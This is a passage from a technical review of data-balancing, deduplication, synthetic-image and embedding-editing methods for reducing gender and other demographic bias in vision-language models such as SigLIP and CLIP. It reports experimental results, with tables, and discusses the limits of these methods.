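$$\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)\big]\Big|\le\epsilon_R\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)\,y_r\big]\Big|\le\epsilon_D$$

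for every group and every word, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs and the two $\epsilon$ are small tolerances. The condition on the left limits representation bias by keeping each group's weighted share close to its target. The condition on the right limits association bias, because it requires the group to have about the same share among pairs with the word as it has overall.

Suppose a dataset has 60 pictures of men, 20 of them captioned "doctor", and 40 pictures of women, five of them captioned "doctor". A third of the men are doctors, but only an eighth of the women. The curator wants both groups to be the same size and to have the same share of doctors.

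| Pictures | Number | Weight | Weighted number | Kept if the curator only discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male doctors | 20 | 0.625 | 12.5 | 5 |
| Female doctors | 5 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 5 |
| Other men | 40 | 0.94 | 37.5 | 35 |
| Other women | 35 | 1.07 | 37.5 | 35 |

This weighting gives five pictures of female doctors half of the total weight of the doctor examples. If three of the five came from one hospital's website, those three would strongly influence what the model learns about female doctors.

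Alabdulmohsin and colleagues treated each weight as the probability of keeping a pair, so no weight could exceed 1, and they kept as many pairs as the conditions allowed. In the example, this would keep 80 of the 100 pictures but only ten of the 25 doctors (last column). In the real experiments they could keep 90% of the pairs, presumably because most web pictures show nobody with a recorded gender.

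They labelled gender and occupation twice, once with an image classifier and once by searching the caption for words, and balanced every combination of the two sets of labels. Merging the labels first could hide a bias. In their example of eight image-caption pairs, half of each group has the occupation if a label from either source counts, but if only the image labels count, half of one group has it and none of the other does.

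### Two biases that respond differently

The researchers trained models of two sizes on 100 million or 1 billion pairs from the English part of WebLI, with three runs for each setting. To measure representation bias, they had each model choose between "man" and "woman" for 8,000 ImageNet pictures, few of which show people. A model with no preference would give the two words equal probability on average. Training on more web data did not reduce the preference for "man", but balancing the data did at both dataset sizes.

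The researchers measured association bias by comparing how strongly the models linked each occupation with photographs of men and of women. The photographs came from two collections of faces, FairFace and UTKFace, and a collection of everyday scenes called MIAP. Without balancing, longer training made this bias worse. Balancing reduced it ($p<10^{-6}$).

The timing of the balanced data mattered for representation bias but not for association bias. Some models switched between the original and the balanced data after 10% or 90% of training. Representation bias depended heavily on the data used last, even if it was used for only the final 10% of training. A developer can therefore reduce this bias with a short period of further training on balanced data, but a short period on ordinary web data could also bring it back. Association bias depended on how much of the training used balanced data.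 The difference may arise because a model can quickly correct a general preference for one word, while associations consist of many separate links. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend using balanced data from the start.

The models became fairer without losing the ability to recognise gender. Balancing made no significant difference to how well they distinguished men from women in photographs, so they could presumably still match a photograph to a caption that says "father" or "mother".

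### Proxies for gender

A model may link pilots with men even if the dataset shows equal numbers of male and female pilots. Cockpits look like machinery, and if machinery appears mostly with men elsewhere in the data, it becomes a proxy for gender. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues asked a language model for things that might connect gender with occupations and got 42, including briefcases, helmets, handcuffs and sewing. They then made a second balanced dataset in which gender was also uncorrelated with these proxies.

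Balancing proxies as well as gender and occupation led to more association bias than balancing gender and occupation alone. The difference was clear with a billion pairs ($p<10^{-4}$) and borderline with 100 million ($p=0.056$). The researchers think the extra conditions compete with the original ones when no set of weights can satisfy them all. In theory, an incomplete list of proxies can also increase bias, because if two proxies push a model's answer in opposite directions, removing only one leaves the other with nothing to offset it.

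They also list lower representation bias as a benefit of proxies. Their test doesn't support this as a general finding, because the two balanced datasets did not differ significantly ($p=0.46$ and $p=0.74$). The benefit seemed to appear mainly in models with longer embeddings and more training data.

### Better classification, worse search

Balancing slightly improved most object recognition results but made image search worse. With ten labelled examples per class, accuracy rose from 50.4% to 50.9% on ImageNet and from 71.9% to 73.3% on cat and dog breeds, but fell by less than a percentage point on two of the nine recognition tests.

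The likely reason is that M4 removes pictures of people. It discarded only a tenth of all pairs, but an object detector then assigned about a quarter fewer "adult" labels to the data. Few ImageNet classes involve people, whereas about 40% of the pictures in MSCOCO, a standard search test, have captions that mention them. When the researchers dropped pictures of people at random instead of using M4, classification again improved and search again got worse. The change in accuracy therefore seems to come from having fewer people in the data rather than from balancing them better. Replacing words such as "woman" with "person" in the captions, which removes no pictures, largely avoided this change, but the researchers left that idea for future work.

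In a further experiment, they first removed pairs whose image and text matched poorly, then trained SigLIP models on 10 billion examples with and without M4. They showed each model a photograph of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a given occupation. The gap is the difference between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman, so choosing the man 70% of the time would give a gap of 40 points. The table gives the largest gap for any occupation.

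| Measure | Without M4 | With M4 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap, FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| Largest gap, UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| Largest gap, MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| MSCOCO, right caption in the top five | 86.0% | 87.1% |

Here M4 reduced the largest gap by 12% to 28%, and search improved too. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues credit the cleaner data and the newer type of model for removing the loss in performance. They changed both at once and also trained for longer, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped. The balanced dataset included proxies, which had made association bias worse in the earlier models, so a version without them might have reduced the gaps further. Even after balancing, the model still chose one gender about 65% of the time for the most skewed occupation on FairFace.

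### SigLIP 2

Google then applied this kind of filtering to WebLI to reduce both representation and association bias in a released family of models, described in *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025). Several of M4's developers also worked on SigLIP 2. Representation bias here is the distance from an even split, so a score of 35.5 means that the model matches random pictures with "men" rather than "women" 85.5% of the time. The income gap in the table is the largest difference in accuracy between income groups on Dollar Street, the collection of household photographs.

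| Image encoder | SigLIP, representation bias | SigLIP 2, representation bias | SigLIP, income gap | SigLIP 2, income gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 (86 million parameters) | 35.6 | 19.4 | 30.2 | 29.7 |
| L/16 (303 million) | 35.5 | 7.3 | 32.0 | 31.1 |
| So400m/14 (400 million) | 33.3 | 7.4 | 30.5 | 29.7 |

The fall in representation bias is large, and it appears at every model size and image resolution for which both versions exist. SigLIP 2 also differs from SigLIP in its training tasks and mix of languages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect. The language mix is unlikely to explain the fall, because an earlier SigLIP model trained on multilingual data scored 37.3.

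Tschannen and colleagues observe that larger models have less representation bias. But the original SigLIP showed almost no such trend, and in SigLIP 2 nearly all of the difference is between the B models and the rest. The B models also had an extra stage at the end of training, in which a larger model helped choose the examples. That stage may have undone some of the balancing, since representation bias depends so much on the last data a model is trained on.

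The income gap hardly changed, as expected, since balancing men and women doesn't add photographs of poor homes. The paper gives no figure for association bias, the harder of the two biases to reduce. A model could score 7.3 and still link nurses with women and mechanics with men, as long as the two tendencies roughly cancel out.

### Removing near-duplicates

Curation can also change the balance of groups unintentionally. SemDeDup shrinks a dataset by clustering the pictures' CLIP embeddings, finding sets of very similar pictures within each cluster and keeping one picture from each set. *FairDeDup* (Slyman, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used SemDeDup to halve LAION-400M and measured the effect on different groups.

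Their own method, FairDeDup, changes only which picture is kept from each set of near-duplicates. It uses written descriptions of 110 combinations of age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. Within each cluster, the method tracks how closely the pictures kept so far resemble each description. From the next set of near-duplicates, it keeps the picture closest to the description least represented so far. If it has kept mostly young White men from a cluster of doctors, it is more likely to keep a picture of an older Black woman from the next set. Because it treats each cluster separately, it can't make up for a lack of female doctors by keeping more female nurses.

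The researchers trained a CLIP model on each version of the data and tested it on FACET, a set of photographs labelled with 52 occupations and other roles. The table shows the difference between groups in how often the model recognised the right role, in percentage points.

| Groups compared | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women, average role | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
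| Men and women, worst role | 30.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| Lighter and darker skin, average role | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Lighter and darker skin, worst role | 35.4 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| Middle-aged and younger, average role | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Middle-aged and older, average role | 9.8 | 9.6 | 8.7 |

Removing near-duplicates widened the gender gaps and had mixed effects on the other gaps. Ordinary accuracy barely changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed these effects. On ImageNet, the right class was among the model's top five guesses 89.9% of the time with the full data and 89.7% with either half.

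FairDeDup reversed some of the harm. Slyman and colleagues describe it as consistently fairer than SemDeDup, which fits their results for gender, skin tone and race but not for age, where the average gap between middle-aged and younger people was larger with FairDeDup than with either of the other datasets. Because they trained one model per dataset, differences of about a point could be due to chance.

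In a smaller test of the effect on the data itself, the researchers removed near-duplicates from FACET's labelled pictures, repeating the process with ten different clusterings. The share of people not labelled as men fell from 32.9% to 31.9% with SemDeDup and to 32.3% with FairDeDup. FairDeDup can choose only among pictures in the same cluster, so it can do little to balance male and female dancers if they fall into different clusters.

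### Synthetic people in the same scenes

If a dataset contains only five female doctors, a curator can generate synthetic images of more instead of giving those five extra weight. In *SocialCounterfactuals*, Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion to generate images of people in 260 occupations, changing their race, gender or physical characteristics while keeping the rest of each picture as similar as possible. They generated 5.4 million images and kept about 171,000, or 3%. One filter kept only sets of images in which CLIP could recognise the intended characteristics. This raised the share of accurate pictures in a sample from 90.8% to 97.5%, but it probably also favoured people with the features CLIP associates with their group.

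Each set of images varies two characteristics at once, so it can reveal biases that depend on the combination, such as when a search for "construction worker" returns mainly Latino men. All six models that Howard and colleagues tested returned uneven results for neutral searches, with the most uneven results for combinations of race and gender. They report that further training on the images made search results more even.

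Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, kept real photographs and replaced only the people. For each picture in a subset of MSCOCO, they masked the person and had an image generator fill the gap 30 times with a man and 30 times with a woman. They then kept the one man and one woman that best matched the description and preserved the objects and colours of the original. Each background therefore appears once with a man and once with a woman, without anyone having to list what it contains.

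They compared this with ordinary resampling by training an image classifier to name objects. "Leakage" in the table measures how much more the model's answers reveal about a person's gender than the correct labels do. To calculate the gender ratio, they hid the people in the test pictures, had the model guess their gender and divided the more common guess by the less common one.

| Training data | Object accuracy | Gender ratio | Leakage |
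|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 66.4 | 6.3 | 13.4 |
| Repeating rarer combinations | 62.6 | 3.8 | 9.7 |
| Discarding common combinations | 58.3 | 2.0 | 12.2 |
| Originals plus synthetic versions | 66.9 | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| Synthetic versions only | 66.0 | 1.1 | 7.5 |

Synthetic versions reduced both measures of bias with almost no loss of accuracy, while discarding photographs lowered accuracy by eight points. In one captioning model, the two kinds of resampling raised a similar leakage score from 2.2 to 3.5 and 4.1, while synthetic data lowered it to 0.3.

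Adding synthetic versions to the originals left a much more uneven gender ratio than using synthetic versions alone. This may be because most of the original people are men, so most of the added ones are women, and the model can associate traces of the image generator with women. The experiment used about 28,000 photographs. Generating 30 candidates per group for hundreds of millions of web pictures would take far more computation.

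### Correcting the embeddings afterwards

Developers can also edit a finished model's embeddings instead of changing its training data. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, compared five such methods on three models. Their own method finds the directions in the embedding space that best predict gender, removes each embedding's component along them and puts the same neutral value in its place. For a CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 encoder, it reduced gender skew in image search by 59%, and the share of searches that put the right picture first rose slightly, from 58.9% to 59.7%. In classification, it reduced the gap between groups by only 14%, and accuracy fell from 52.2% to 51.3%. An older method, which overwrites the 100 individual numbers most closely tied to gender, reduced search skew almost as much (57%), but a simple classifier could still identify gender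 from the edited embeddings 94% of the time. Removing five directions lowered that figure to 68%, and removing ten lowered it to 59%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Removing more directions can also damage other information. When Zhao and colleagues removed ten directions for race, a classifier's accuracy at identifying age fell from 60% to 47%. These methods take far less computation than retraining, but whoever uses the model has to choose the groups and decide how much other information to lose.

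### Why balanced data can leave bias behind

Researchers knew that balancing data had limits before they applied it to web data. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018) reported that image models trained on balanced data still made biased predictions. One reason is that a picture contains many more clues to gender than anyone labels. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022) describes classifiers trained to tell pictures of women from pictures of men with either the person or the background hidden. The researchers found these clues throughout the datasets and doubt that anyone can remove them all.

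Combinations of objects can also reveal gender, even when each object is balanced. Suppose a dataset has 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group have a briefcase and half have a helmet, with some people having both or neither. If 50 of the men have both objects and 50 have neither, while every woman has exactly one, the two objects together reveal everyone's gender. M4's conditions would detect this only if the curator had listed the combination as its own label. Hirota and colleagues make this argument against resampling in general.

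Similarly, a dataset with 50 White men and 50 Black women is balanced by gender and by race but has no Black men or White women. M4 can handle overlapping groups, so a curator could list all four combinations. With two genders, six races and three age bands, there would be 36 groups, each needing its own condition for every occupation. Some groups would have too few pictures to balance, and meeting one condition would make others harder to meet, as happened with proxies.

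The group labels are also guesses, as they are in the audits of web data. If the image classifier mistakes some male nurses for women, the dataset will still have the wrong proportions after M4 balances it. FairDeDup has a similar weakness, because it relies on CLIP to identify which pictures resemble "an older Black woman".

Balancing data by gender also doesn't stop a model from representing gender. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024) reports that every model trained on a balanced selection of CelebA's celebrity photographs still encoded it. This isn't necessarily a fault, but later training on unbalanced data could turn that information into a bias again. Balancing also changed the correlations between other characteristics. The researchers consider the largest increase, which involved black hair, harmless here, but increases in other datasets might not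 be.

### The case for partial gains

One reply to these objections is that a partial improvement is worth having if it sacrifices little data or accuracy and takes little computing time. M4 discarded a tenth of the pairs, and in the SigLIP experiment the balanced model was less biased and slightly more accurate. FairDeDup took about an hour on a 32-processor machine to choose which pictures to keep, in addition to the time for clustering, which SemDeDup also requires. Developers already filter and deduplicate web data, and Slyman and colleagues argue that a method that preserves the bias of the full dataset is better than one that adds to it.

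These results are a good reason to balance data routinely, but not to treat a balanced model as fair. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend combining balancing with corrections during and after training, and they do not settle which groups and associations should count. The risk is that developers will publish the measure that improves most easily. A recruiter who uses a model to search for photographs of engineers needs to know its gender gap for engineers, and cannot infer that from a low average preference for "man".
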